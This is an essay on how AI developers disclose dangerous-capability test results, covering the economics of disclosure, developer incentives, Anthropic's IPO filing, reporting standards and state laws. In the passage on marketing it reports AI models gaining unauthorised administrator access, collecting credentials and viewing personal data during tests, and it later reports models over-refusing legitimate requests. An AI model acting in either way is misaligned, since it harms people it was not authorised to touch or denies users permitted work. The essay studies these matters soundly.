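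*Humans Against Virus or Humans Against Humans* (Forero, Moreno and Ospina, 2021) estimates that keeping people's health information private during Covid cost the United States between $5.9 trillion and $6.7 trillion. If everyone knew who was infected, healthy people could safely work and trade with each other. Testing alone helped much less in the paper's model, because people who learned that they were infected but had no symptoms had no reason to reduce their activity. The estimate depends on people knowing an unrealistic amount about each other's health, and it ignores the value of privacy. But it supports the idea that specific information does more good than a general warning, because it lets unaffected people carry on as usual.

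### Can AI developers follow such rules?

In the models that recommend vagueness, the authority commits to its rule before it learns the truth. Kamenica (2019) explains that this power to commit distinguishes such models from other theories of communication. Without that power, an authority could promise to hide only moderate dangers and then hide a severe one. People who suspected this would stop trusting the vague announcements, and the benefit of vagueness would disappear.

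AI developers have made much weaker commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind's framework mentions informing governments about critical abilities but lets the company decide what to tell them, and does not commit the company to publishing evaluation reports. A developer also profits from the product it tests, unlike the health authorities in these models. The theoretical case for withholding results is therefore much weaker for a developer than for a trusted public body with a fixed rule.

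### When a true announcement destroys value

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can make people worse off even if nobody misunderstands it. In a simple version of his argument, one farmer will harvest 200 sacks of corn in a wet year and none in a dry year, and another farmer will harvest the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Before they know the weather, the farmers can agree to share, which guarantees each of them 100 sacks. If somebody announces the weather first, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. The total harvest is the same, but before the announcement both farmers would have preferred the guarantee.

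Hirshleifer (1971) concluded in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that cautious people in this position would pay to keep the news secret until they had traded. The loss disappears if they have already made their agreement. The news may also do more good than harm if it comes early enough to change what they produce, for instance if the unlucky farmer can still plant a different crop.

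For AI, the agreement to share risk could be insurance against cyberattacks. If a developer announces that an encryption method is broken, companies that use it may no longer be able to buy cover at a reasonable price. Companies that are already insured don't have this problem. More importantly, a company that can replace the method in time avoids the attack, which is worth far more than insurance against it. Hirshleifer's argument is therefore a weak reason to hide flaws that people can repair, and a better reason to hide those that nobody can do anything about.

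Attackers hear public announcements too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI tries to help a defender. The AI can tell whether the defender is strong or weak, but the attacker can't. Without further information, the attacker makes only a minor attack. If the defender is strong, the AI can prove it publicly, and the attacker gives up. But when the AI stays silent, the attacker can then infer that the defender is weak, and launches a major attack. On average, the defender does worse than it would without the AI, even though the AI tells only the truth. Similarly, a public list of banks that passed a hacking test could invite worse attacks on the banks missing from it.

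Announcing a precaution in advance can also backfire. *Trust matters more than transparency*, an article from IAST, a research institute in Toulouse, warns that people who expect a quarantine may do what it is meant to prevent, such as leaving an infected city while they still can. Similarly, a developer that announced it would withdraw a downloadable model next week would give people a reason to copy the model now.

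### Conditions under which disclosure lowers welfare

Disclosure lowers welfare when the benefits people lose and the help to attackers outweigh the harm avoided and the gains from better-informed use. If the results are true, theory requires at least one of the following for this to happen on average:

- Readers misread the results in a predictable direction, for instance by taking a worst-case test as a description of the ordinary product.
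- The results change what other people do, for instance by guiding attackers, overloading security teams or making insurance unavailable.
- Somebody selects which results reach the public, and readers don't allow for the selection.

None of these is far-fetched for AI, but none is enough by itself, because the benefits of publishing may still outweigh the harm. Fear causes a net loss only if people also give up AI use that would have done more good than harm.

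Theory doesn't require the following conditions, but they make a loss more likely:

- Nobody can reduce the danger, or the people who can would have done so after a private warning.
- The danger was small to begin with, so even a complete repair prevents little harm.
- Users have no good substitute and stay away for a long time.
- Attackers would have struggled to find the published details themselves, and defenders are slow to install repairs.

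## Where do a developer's interests differ from the public's?

An AI developer usually sells what it tests, unlike the government in Furno's model. When deciding what to publish, the developer has to think about customers, investors and rivals as well as safety, so its choice may not suit the public.

| | Good for society | Bad for society |
|---|---|---|
| Good for the developer | Tests show that a model gives reliable medical advice, and hospitals buy it | A vague warning makes a model sound powerful and attracts investors, but tells nobody what to repair |
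| Bad for the developer | A test shows that an assistant leaks private data, and its customers move to a safer rival | A developer publishes the prompts that defeat its safeguards before it has fixed them |

The profit motive can make a developer publish too little about one danger and too much about another. A company that cared only about profit would publish the medical results and keep the prompts secret, and the public would be happy with both decisions. But it would also hide the leak and publish the vague warning, against the public's interest.

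### Why silence should give bad news away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that a seller gains little by hiding bad news, because buyers will guess it. Suppose three developers sell AI assistants to hospitals. Each knows from testing how good its own model is. If hospitals knew too, they would pay $90 a month for the first, $60 for the second and $30 for the third. A developer can publish its result or withhold it, but can't fake it.

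If all three developers keep quiet, a hospital can't tell their models apart and pays the average, $60, for any of them. The developer with the $90 model does better by publishing, so it publishes. Hospitals then know that a silent developer has one of the other two models, and they offer $45. Now the developer with the $60 model does better by publishing too. Hospitals can then work out that the one silent developer's model is worth $30.

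If this argument held for dangerous-capability tests, nobody would need to press developers to publish. But it depends on three assumptions that are all doubtful for AI: that buyers know the developer has a result, that publishing has no other drawbacks, and that everyone agrees which results are bad.

### When nobody knows whether a test took place

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed what happens when a silent company may have nothing to report. Suppose that 300 of 600 developers have tested their models. Of the tested models, 100 are worth $90 each, 100 are worth $60 and 100 are worth $30. The 300 untested models are worth $60 on average.

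The 100 developers with the worst results don't publish them, and hospitals can't distinguish these developers from the 300 that never tested. Hospitals now pay $52.50 for any model without published results, which is the average value of those models. A developer with a $30 model therefore earns $22.50 a month more from each hospital by hiding its result. It can keep doing this because most developers that publish no results have none to hide.

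If an AI developer publishes no test results on biological weapons, outsiders can't tell why. The developer may have run no test, run one and disliked the result, or run a weak test that was unlikely to find anything.

An obvious remedy, making every developer publish any result it has, can discourage testing, as Shavell (1994) explains in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*. Suppose the duty works perfectly, so hospitals believe a developer that says it has no results. An untested model then sells for $60. A tested model sells for $90, $60 or $30, which is still $60 on average, but the developer also has to pay for the test, so it earns more on average by not testing.

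Without the duty, if hospitals expected every developer to test, they would assume that a silent one was hiding a bad result and pay it only $30 a month. Testing would then earn a developer an average of $30 a month more from each hospital. The duty removes that reward because hospitals can take silence to mean that a developer has not tested.

Shavell did not think this was always a loss. Sellers who can hide bad results may spend too much looking for good ones, and a seller will still test if the result helps it make a better product that buyers will pay more for. This argument is weaker for dangerous-capability tests, because much of the benefit goes to people who are not customers. A hospital will not pay a developer more for discovering that the developer's model could help someone attack a different hospital. A rule that requires developers to run the tests as well as disclose the results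 would avoid the problem.

### Who pays for candour?

A candid developer may lose customers to a rival that has the same fault but hasn't disclosed it. The effect on society depends on where the customers go, as another example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose 100 million people use AI, and 40 million of them are customers of one developer, which makes $100 a year in profit on each customer. Each user gets $200 a year of benefit from AI, after subtracting what they pay for it. The developer is deciding whether to publish an alarming test result.

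| Readers' reaction | Customers the developer loses | Its lost profit | Benefits lost by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of its customers switch to a rival | 2 million | $200 million | Almost nothing |
| 5% of all users give up AI | 2 million | $200 million | $1 billion |

In the first case, society loses almost nothing when the developer publishes, because the rival gains what the developer loses. The developer may still keep quiet to save $200 million. In the second case, users lose a lot and other developers lose $300 million in profit, but the developer that publishes loses no more than in the first. It therefore has no financial reason to care whether its announcement sends people to a competitor or away from AI altogether, although this is the most important difference for everyone else.

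Alarm about one company can easily spread to the rest. In 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that warnings from Coxon, whom it calls a low-level employee, had 142 million views on the social network X. The politicians who responded talked about AI in general rather than singling out his former employer. Representative Don Beyer called for broad regulation of AI, and Senator Ted Cruz, who usually advocates racing China, said the technology needed guardrails. Coxon gave a personal opinion, not a test result, but a frightening model report could have the same effect.

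Such spillovers also weaken Grossman and Milgrom's argument. Silence hurts a developer in their example because hospitals think worse of it than of the others. If people respond to one company's bad result by distrusting all AI, a silent company looks no worse than a candid one. The companies then share an interest in saying less. According to Axios, the companies were already worried that the public disliked AI and that both American parties might rush to slow it down before the election.

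### Do developers leave things out?

Audits show large gaps in what developers publish, but not always the reasons for them. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* compared seven companies. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangers such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. Readers could not tell which of the other four, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, had looked for such dangers or what they had found, which is the situation Dye described.

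The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers much more than safety. It scores companies on 100 items, including their training data, their tests and how people use their models.

| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 |

The researchers changed the list of companies each time and many of the items in 2025, so the averages are not strictly comparable from year to year. The 2024 edition is more useful for judging motives. That year the researchers asked the companies for information before scoring them, and on average the companies answered about 17 items with information they had never made public. A company determined to hide those facts would probably not have given them to a university on request. Cost or indifference better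 explains why they had not been published.

Other gaps look deliberate. Companies remain especially secretive about their training data, which could help competitors or people who want to sue for copyright infringement. They are concealing commercial secrets, but not necessarily dangers.

Some reports were only late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and its model card in August. These delays look more like haste than concealment, because a company that wanted to hide a result would not publish it a month later. They may still harm the public, since people start using a new model at once and few will go back to read a late report. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced).

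The audits contain no direct evidence that a developer hid a dangerous result, but they were unlikely to contain any, because the auditors scored only what companies had published or were willing to provide. Haste and cost explain many of the gaps well, though ruling out concealment would require access to the companies' internal test records.

### Can a warning be an advertisement?

The opposite complaint, that developers exaggerate danger to make their products look powerful, predates ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, and held back the full version because people might use it maliciously, for instance to produce fake news. Journalists described it in headlines as too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused the company of playing up the risk for publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the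 full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 is weak by today's standards and its release did little harm, but this does not prove that the critics were right. OpenAI may not have known in February that the danger was small. A company that was sincerely unsure how people would use a new tool might well release it gradually, watch for misuse, and release the rest when it found little.

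Critics made the same charge about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells*, a report from the news agency AFP, quotes two of them. David Sacks, who headed President Trump's council of technology advisers, said Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics". Alex Stamos, of the startup Corridor, mocked its "marketing schtick" of presenting terribly dangerous products with cute cartoons. Both objected to how Anthropic presented the danger, but Sacks also said that the world had to take the threat seriously, and Stamos agreed that AI hacking was a real danger.

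Timing has added to the suspicion. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". Anthropic's proposal depended on developers around the world agreeing to an enforceable deal. A leading company loses much less from a slowdown that binds every competitor than from one it adopts alone, so the proposal is weak evidence that Anthropic would sacrifice its own interests. But proposing a slowdown is also an odd way to attract investors, who are buying the company's growth.

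The marketing theory is plausible because a dangerous ability can also attract buyers. By Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning, a developer whose model is good at hacking has a reason to publish that test result even if nobody asks for it.

By the same reasoning, a company that published dangers only to impress people would publicise a model's skill at hacking but keep quiet about a model that makes mistakes, leaks data or acts without permission. Anthropic has not entirely followed that pattern. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports the company's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at somebody's personal information. This would not attract a customer deciding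 whether to give the model access to her accounts. But Anthropic made the disclosure in a filing to investors, who could sue if it left out something important, so the law may explain the disclosure better than candour does.

### How much do the companies give up?

The best reply to the charge that these warnings are marketing is that the companies have turned away business. Anthropic held Mythos back for about nine weeks before it sold a model of the same class to the general public. Whether such a delay makes a warning more believable depends on how much it costs the company.

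Suppose that delaying a model's release costs a company $500 million in sales and brings publicity worth $300 million. A company with an ordinary model would lose $200 million by pretending it was dangerous, so the public could take the delay as a sign that the danger was real. If the publicity were worth $700 million, the company would gain $200 million by bluffing, and the delay would not be evidence of danger. Nobody outside Anthropic knows either figure for Mythos.

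The delay may have cost less than it appears. Mills reports that Anthropic admitted underestimating how much computing power it would need. A company already short of computing power can't sell much more access to a large new model, whether or not the model is dangerous.

The safeguards on the later models are better evidence, because a company that merely wanted to look dangerous would not need safeguards that drove paying customers away. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, customers complained that the first Fable and Mythos releases refused too many legitimate requests. Business customers also disliked a requirement that Anthropic store their data to check for misuse. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists this requirement among the reasons the company's growth slowed in the third quarter, although revenue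 still rose by 45% in three months. He also blames several unpopular models and strong competition, so nobody can say how much the safeguards slowed growth.

Anthropic then relaxed its filters. It said that updated models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. This could be pure gain if the old filters mostly stopped harmless requests, but it could also let more harmful requests through. The percentages can't show which is true, because they measure interruptions and not the dangerous requests that the filters missed.

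OpenAI took a more cautious tone at the same time. On 1 September 2026, while its own share sale was still at an early stage, it announced GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity and the limits on access. It also warned customers that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop that work. Axios expected both companies to keep alternating between optimism and caution, because they had to persuade investors that their businesses would grow and regulators that they were being careful.

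Anthropic was closer than OpenAI to selling shares, and that day it told customers that its models would refuse less. This counts a little against the theory that companies raise alarm mainly to sell shares, because we might then expect the company closest to its sale to sound the most alarming. But the evidence is one day's announcements from two companies, and OpenAI had more to warn about because of a model it had just tested.

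Outside checks, such as Epoch AI's review of Mythos and the British confirmation of the encryption discovery, show that the companies did not make up the abilities, but not why they chose to talk about them. A true warning can still be good for business. But for someone deciding whether to repair a system, the truth of the warning matters much more than the motive.

### What Anthropic told investors

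Anthropic published the S-1 filing for its share sale on 26 October 2026. American companies must file an S-1 before they first sell shares to the public, and it must describe what could go wrong. Mills compared the length of these risk sections at several technology companies. Anthropic's was the longest at about 69,800 words, followed by the quantum-computing company Quantinuum's at 50,400. Meta's had 15,600.

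The length of the risk list in Anthropic's IPO filing is alone weak evidence of alarm or honesty. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales at the University of Florida, who notes that companies commonly list many risks. This protects them in court, because investors who lose money will find it harder to argue that they weren't warned.

The filing's content is more unusual. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a passage about concerns, some from inside the company, that very advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its most capable models had shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It acknowledged that its safeguards were incomplete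 and that people had already bypassed them.

These statements are consistent with the company's earlier risk report, in which it rated the overall risk as low after accounting for its safeguards. But each document suits its audience, because investors can sue over a danger that a company left out, while customers and regulators want to know that the danger is under control.

People who read the filing disagreed about whether it was alarming. Mills called its warnings "the wildest IPO risk factors in history". Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger by mentioning human extinction only briefly and treating the control of AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He also thought that, to look like a normal company, it had understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. If he is right, the share sale pushed Anthropic towards reassurance, which is the opposite of what we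 would expect if it were using doom as marketing.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The filing has this gap because an S-1 is meant to cover events that could damage the company's reputation, business or finances. An attack on people outside the company matters for that purpose mainly because of the lawsuits, new laws and lost sales that might follow. Those losses would also be smaller than the harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so the victims would bear the rest.

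### The price of speaking out

Anthropic also told investors that its views on safety could hurt its business. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company expected its public positions to bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic listed possible investigations, rules applied only to some companies, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions. It acknowledged that influential political figures had already criticised its statements, and said it expected to keep speaking out.

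This partly supports the companies' reply to the charge of marketing, because a warning that makes powerful enemies has drawbacks as well as publicity value. But the company had to list possible harms in its filing and had no reason to list the benefits of a reputation for caution, so the filing doesn't show which are larger.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is often included in this argument but should not be, because the company would have faced it even if it had never published a dangerous-capability test. Nolan explains that the dispute began when Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass surveillance at home and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases.

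In the summer of 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's models. The controls were no longer in force by October, but the filing listed their return as a risk. A developer that publishes evidence of a weapon-like ability gives its government a reason to restrict sales abroad, and could lose a large part of its market. Foreign users may lose less if they can switch to a rival's model, as women switched pills in 1995, but they would lose more if no rival's model were as good at repairing software.

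Other developers might see the controls that followed Anthropic's published warnings and decide to publish less. That would protect them only if the government had no other way to learn of the dangers, and American and British government institutes already test some models themselves. Officials may have acted on what they learned privately, so it would be wrong to assume that the published warnings caused the controls.

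Public resistance could also slow the construction of data centres, and an AI company without enough of them can't serve more customers, however strong the demand. In August, *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素* (杨) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic was expected to name the public backlash against AI as a key risk. The article cites a May Gallup survey in which 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. At early meetings, investors repeatedly asked Anthropic's finance chief what would happen if construction slowed.

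A person can use a chatbot every day and still help to limit the supply of AI by voting against a data centre. Surveys of chatbot use would not measure this opposition. But model reports may contribute little to it, because until recently much of the opposition to AI concerned visible problems such as electricity bills and lost jobs.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though the company had described its product as a possible danger to humanity. It raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day, although American share indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. This rise does not show that the filing reassured or attracted anyone, because companies tend to price new shares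 cautiously, so they often rise on the first day, and these investors had heard Anthropic's warnings for years.

### When the company and the public want the same thing

The interests of a developer and the public coincide most clearly when the developer can help repair the flaws its model finds. When Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos to repair Firefox, the public got a safer browser, and Anthropic could show future customers what its model was good for. Such a developer gains more from a precise report than from a vague one, because a list of repaired flaws advertises the model better than a general claim that it is dangerous.

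The developer and the public also share an interest in keeping attack methods secret, at least until people have had time to respond. This is especially true when the developer itself is exposed, as Anthropic and OpenAI were to the encryption weaknesses they found.

Reassuring results can also serve both the developer and the public if outsiders can check them. A developer with a reliable medical model wants hospitals to know it is reliable, and patients benefit if hospitals choose that model over a worse one. Grossman and Milgrom's argument works well here, because a hospital can run its own trial and will be suspicious of a developer that refuses to take part.

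A developer has more reason to hide results that embarrass it, but the threat of discovery can bring its interests closer to the public's. Suppose that admitting to a data leak would cost a company $10 million in lost customers, while hiding it and being caught would cost $50 million. Hiding the leak costs less on average only if the chance of being caught is below 20%. Outside testers, journalists and employees who are free to speak raise that chance, which gives the company more reason to disclose the leak itself.

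Pressure from customers does less to make developers disclose findings about misuse. Customers who discover that an assistant leaked their data will leave, but they have much less reason to leave over a model that could have helped somebody attack a stranger. If the attack never happens, or nobody can trace it to the model, the developer may never face any consequences for withholding the finding.

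## How can results be published without needless alarm?

A developer that publishes a frightening test result has to choose what context to give, who should hear first and which details to leave out. These choices can prevent alarm either by helping people understand the danger or by hiding it, though hiding it usually stops working once somebody finds out.

### One finding, written twice

Suppose a developer has tested a new model's knowledge of biology. Both of the following announcements are fictional. The first is a bare alarm:

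> Our new model outperforms expert virologists and has crossed our threshold for biological risk.

The second reports the same result in full:

> With its safeguards off, our new model correctly answered 62 of 100 questions about problems in virology experiments. Virologists averaged 40 on questions in their own specialities. We would expect the model to score between 52 and 71 on a different set of similar questions. Before the test, we decided to add stronger safeguards if the model scored above 40, and we have added them. Answering questions is easier than laboratory work. In a trial, 7 of 100 beginners with the model completed a set of harmless practice tasks, compared with 5 of 100 who had only the internet. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out that the model doubles the success rate. The version on sale blocked 97% of dangerous requests in our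 tests, though a determined person might still get round the safeguards. We estimate that releasing the model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Our nine advisers' estimates ranged from almost zero to 1 in 1,000, and two of them wanted us to delay the release. Giving up the model would not protect you from such an epidemic. We are withholding the test questions and the prompts that got past our filters, but a government institute has seen them and agrees with our conclusions.

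The short version leaves readers to guess whether customers can use the ability, whether a beginner could turn good answers into a virus, and how much the danger has grown. The long version answers all three questions, but it also discloses that the safeguards sometimes fail and that two advisers wanted a delay. It may frighten some readers more, though with better reason.

Its main drawback is length. Few people will read four paragraphs, and a journalist can still put "outperforms expert virologists" in the headline. The developer can make such a headline less likely by mentioning the ability, the safeguards and the laboratory trial together in the first sentence.

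The absolute risk is the weakest part because it rests on opinion. Specialists' forecasts of a large human-caused epidemic have differed 200-fold, so a single figure without the range would look far more certain than it is. An absolute figure may not reassure people either. In the British pill scare, it showed that few women would have a clot. But a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of more than 100,000 deaths means an average of more than ten deaths a year, and many people would find that unacceptable for a chatbot.

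Nobody has tested how the two kinds of announcement affect people's AI use. Furno's simulations give some indirect support for the longer one. In them, reporting separate death rates for young and old people led to fewer deaths and less lost output than reporting a single rate. A developer could similarly tell ordinary users, hospital administrators and laboratory suppliers what the finding means for each of them.

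### What a report that follows STREAM contains

Much of the longer announcement follows STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | What the developer should report | In the fictional announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The danger in question, the scores that would point towards or away from it, and a sample question | Threshold of 40, but no sample question |
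| Test design | Number of questions, and how and by whom the answers were marked | 100 questions, but nothing on marking |
| Model and effort | Exact version, safeguards in place, and how testers tried to bring out the ability | Safeguards off, but no exact version |
| Model's results | Typical scores, uncertainty and number of runs | 62, with a range of 52 to 71 |
| Comparison | How people did on the test, and who they were | Virologists averaged 40 |
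| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would disprove them, forecasts for later models, time allowed for review, and disagreements | Two of nine advisers wanted a delay |

A report earns one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and none for the rest. The information has to be in the report itself, even if the developer has already published it elsewhere, so that readers don't have to search for it. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

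One of the standard's sample texts shows how the standard could prevent alarm. The text describes a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems on which science undergraduates score 60%. Because the test is much easier than real laboratory work, a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks the dangerous ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has it, so more tests are needed. Without this explanation, a reader might take the news that a model had "beaten science students" as proof of danger.

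The standard assesses only the reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe. The first version covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, though they think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. The standard requires a conclusion about the level of risk, but not a numerical estimate.

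The standard should add only modest work for developers, because they can meet many of its criteria in a few sentences. It is unknown whether the standard reduces public alarm. Five people used a draft of it to grade two existing model reports, which helped the designers make the grading more consistent. This did not show whether ordinary readers would understand the reports better, and the main intended readers are specialists.

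### Who should hear first?

| Choice | What it keeps | What it costs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell everyone at once | Anyone can check the finding, and nobody has inside knowledge | Attackers hear before defenders have made repairs | Cryptographers explained Anthropic's November papers within a day because they could read them |
| Tell governments and defenders first | Time for repairs | Leaks, rumours, and continued danger for organisations outside the group | Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release of Mythos |
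| Give different audiences different details | A public account, with more for those who can use it | The public has to trust people who have seen the rest | Mostly expert opinion |

Telling defenders first works best when the group is small or the repair is quick. Suppose each organisation that knows about a finding has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given month. The chance of at least one leak that month is 18% with ten organisations and 55% with 40. A developer that briefs 40 organisations should therefore have a public announcement ready from the first day.

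The head start also has to be long enough to be useful. Before the 1995 pill warning, British officials allowed one day for letters to reach doctors, which was too short.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends different details for different audiences and sorts biology results into three tiers:

- The public gets the research question, the general method, the type of people who took part, a harmless sample task, the study's limitations and the main findings. These include the level of risk before and after safeguards.
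- Trusted networks, such as governments, other developers and selected researchers, also get a full description of the threat, the detailed methods and a detailed interpretation of the results.
- Only people who need it to reduce the danger, such as the developer or a national security agency, get information on how to exploit a particular model. Others may see it once the developer has fixed the weakness, or after a set time such as 12 months.

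The tiers keep the most dangerous details from attackers, but they may also leave the public with less detail about alarming results than about reassuring ones. According to the Forum, some experts want developers to publish more detail when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the level of risk. Each rule makes sense for security, despite the imbalance they create together.

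Developers can correct much of this imbalance while following the Forum's guidance. The fictional announcement describes an alarming result, the safeguards, the laboratory trial and their limits without giving attackers instructions.

Canada's AI safety institute gives advice for all kinds of AI tests in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the country's innovation department (ISED). It recommends being as open as possible by default and asks testers to disclose any ties to the developer. It also distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers who have to fix the problems.

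Testers should also explain whose behaviour the test represents, such as a typical user who asks once or an attacker who asks in hundreds of different ways. This matters for the claim that safeguards blocked 97% of dangerous requests. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a 78% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that recognises one trick may stop all its variations, but the 97% figure still understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

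ISED also wants testers to report the uncertainty in a score. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions. If its successor scores 87, the increase may be due to chance, which would not justify a headline that AI has become more dangerous.

The institute would withhold some material for reasons that have little to do with attackers. If testers publish all their questions, developers may train later models on them, and a high score will then show only that the model has seen the answers. But if the questions are secret, outsiders can't check them for mistakes. An independent institute could reduce this problem by holding the questions and running the test itself.

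### What the law requires

Developers are no longer completely free to decide what to publish. *California SB 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model using more than 100 trillion trillion calculations, and its strictest rules apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, whose final wording is in *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's rules. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table gives the rules for the largest developers.

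| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must publish | A safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks | The same as in California |
| May go to officials only | Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models, normally every three months, and serious incidents within 15 days | The full framework and model report, and serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The same summaries, and serious incidents within 72 hours |
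| Developers may remove | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger the company's cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | The same as in California |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | In use; the AI Act's timetable allowed enforcement from August 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of the three requires a developer to publish everything it finds. But California and New York require companies to describe what they have removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years. This is better than removing material without saying so, because readers know that something is missing and an investigator can ask for it later.

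The state laws may do little to prevent needless alarm, because a summary can comply even if it leaves out how much a model would help a real attacker and how large the danger is. Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. As written, the ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, but not true statements that people misunderstand.

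They also leave out many of the dangers that users could avoid. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An assistant that sometimes sends a customer's private data to the wrong person would not normally qualify, although she could reduce that danger by disconnecting her email.

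California's lawmakers at first wanted the public to see developers' assessments of the risks from their internal use of AI. Amendments replaced this with confidential summaries for officials, according to a California Legislature analysis. Internal use matters because, as Delaney points out in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, companies run their most capable models for weeks before releasing them. But if officials receive a summary only every three months, a model could go from first use to public release between two summaries, and officials would get no advance warning.

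According to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, California's SB 53 trusts companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence because they know most about their models, while government bodies check their claims. A year after the law passed, the state still had to work out how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports. Its emergency office must produce public summaries of incidents, without company names, starting in January 2027.

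New York is still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act, which the governor signed in its final form in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November and that large developers have until 1 January to register. Illinois has also passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares all three states.

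Congress could still override these laws. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed suspending state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft would also have overridden state laws, while letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). By the end of September the Senate talks had stalled, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not introduce a bill before the election. In November the states were still carrying out their own laws.

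Legal deadlines seem to encourage developers to publish more. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. However, several of these companies had published frameworks before any law required them.

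### How frightened should the public be?

Jody Lanard, a risk-communication consultant who has advised the World Health Organization, told Quartz early in the Covid pandemic that officials should try to give the public "the same level of fear or lack of fear as their own". She thought this was easy to understand but very hard to do for officials who are afraid of public fear.

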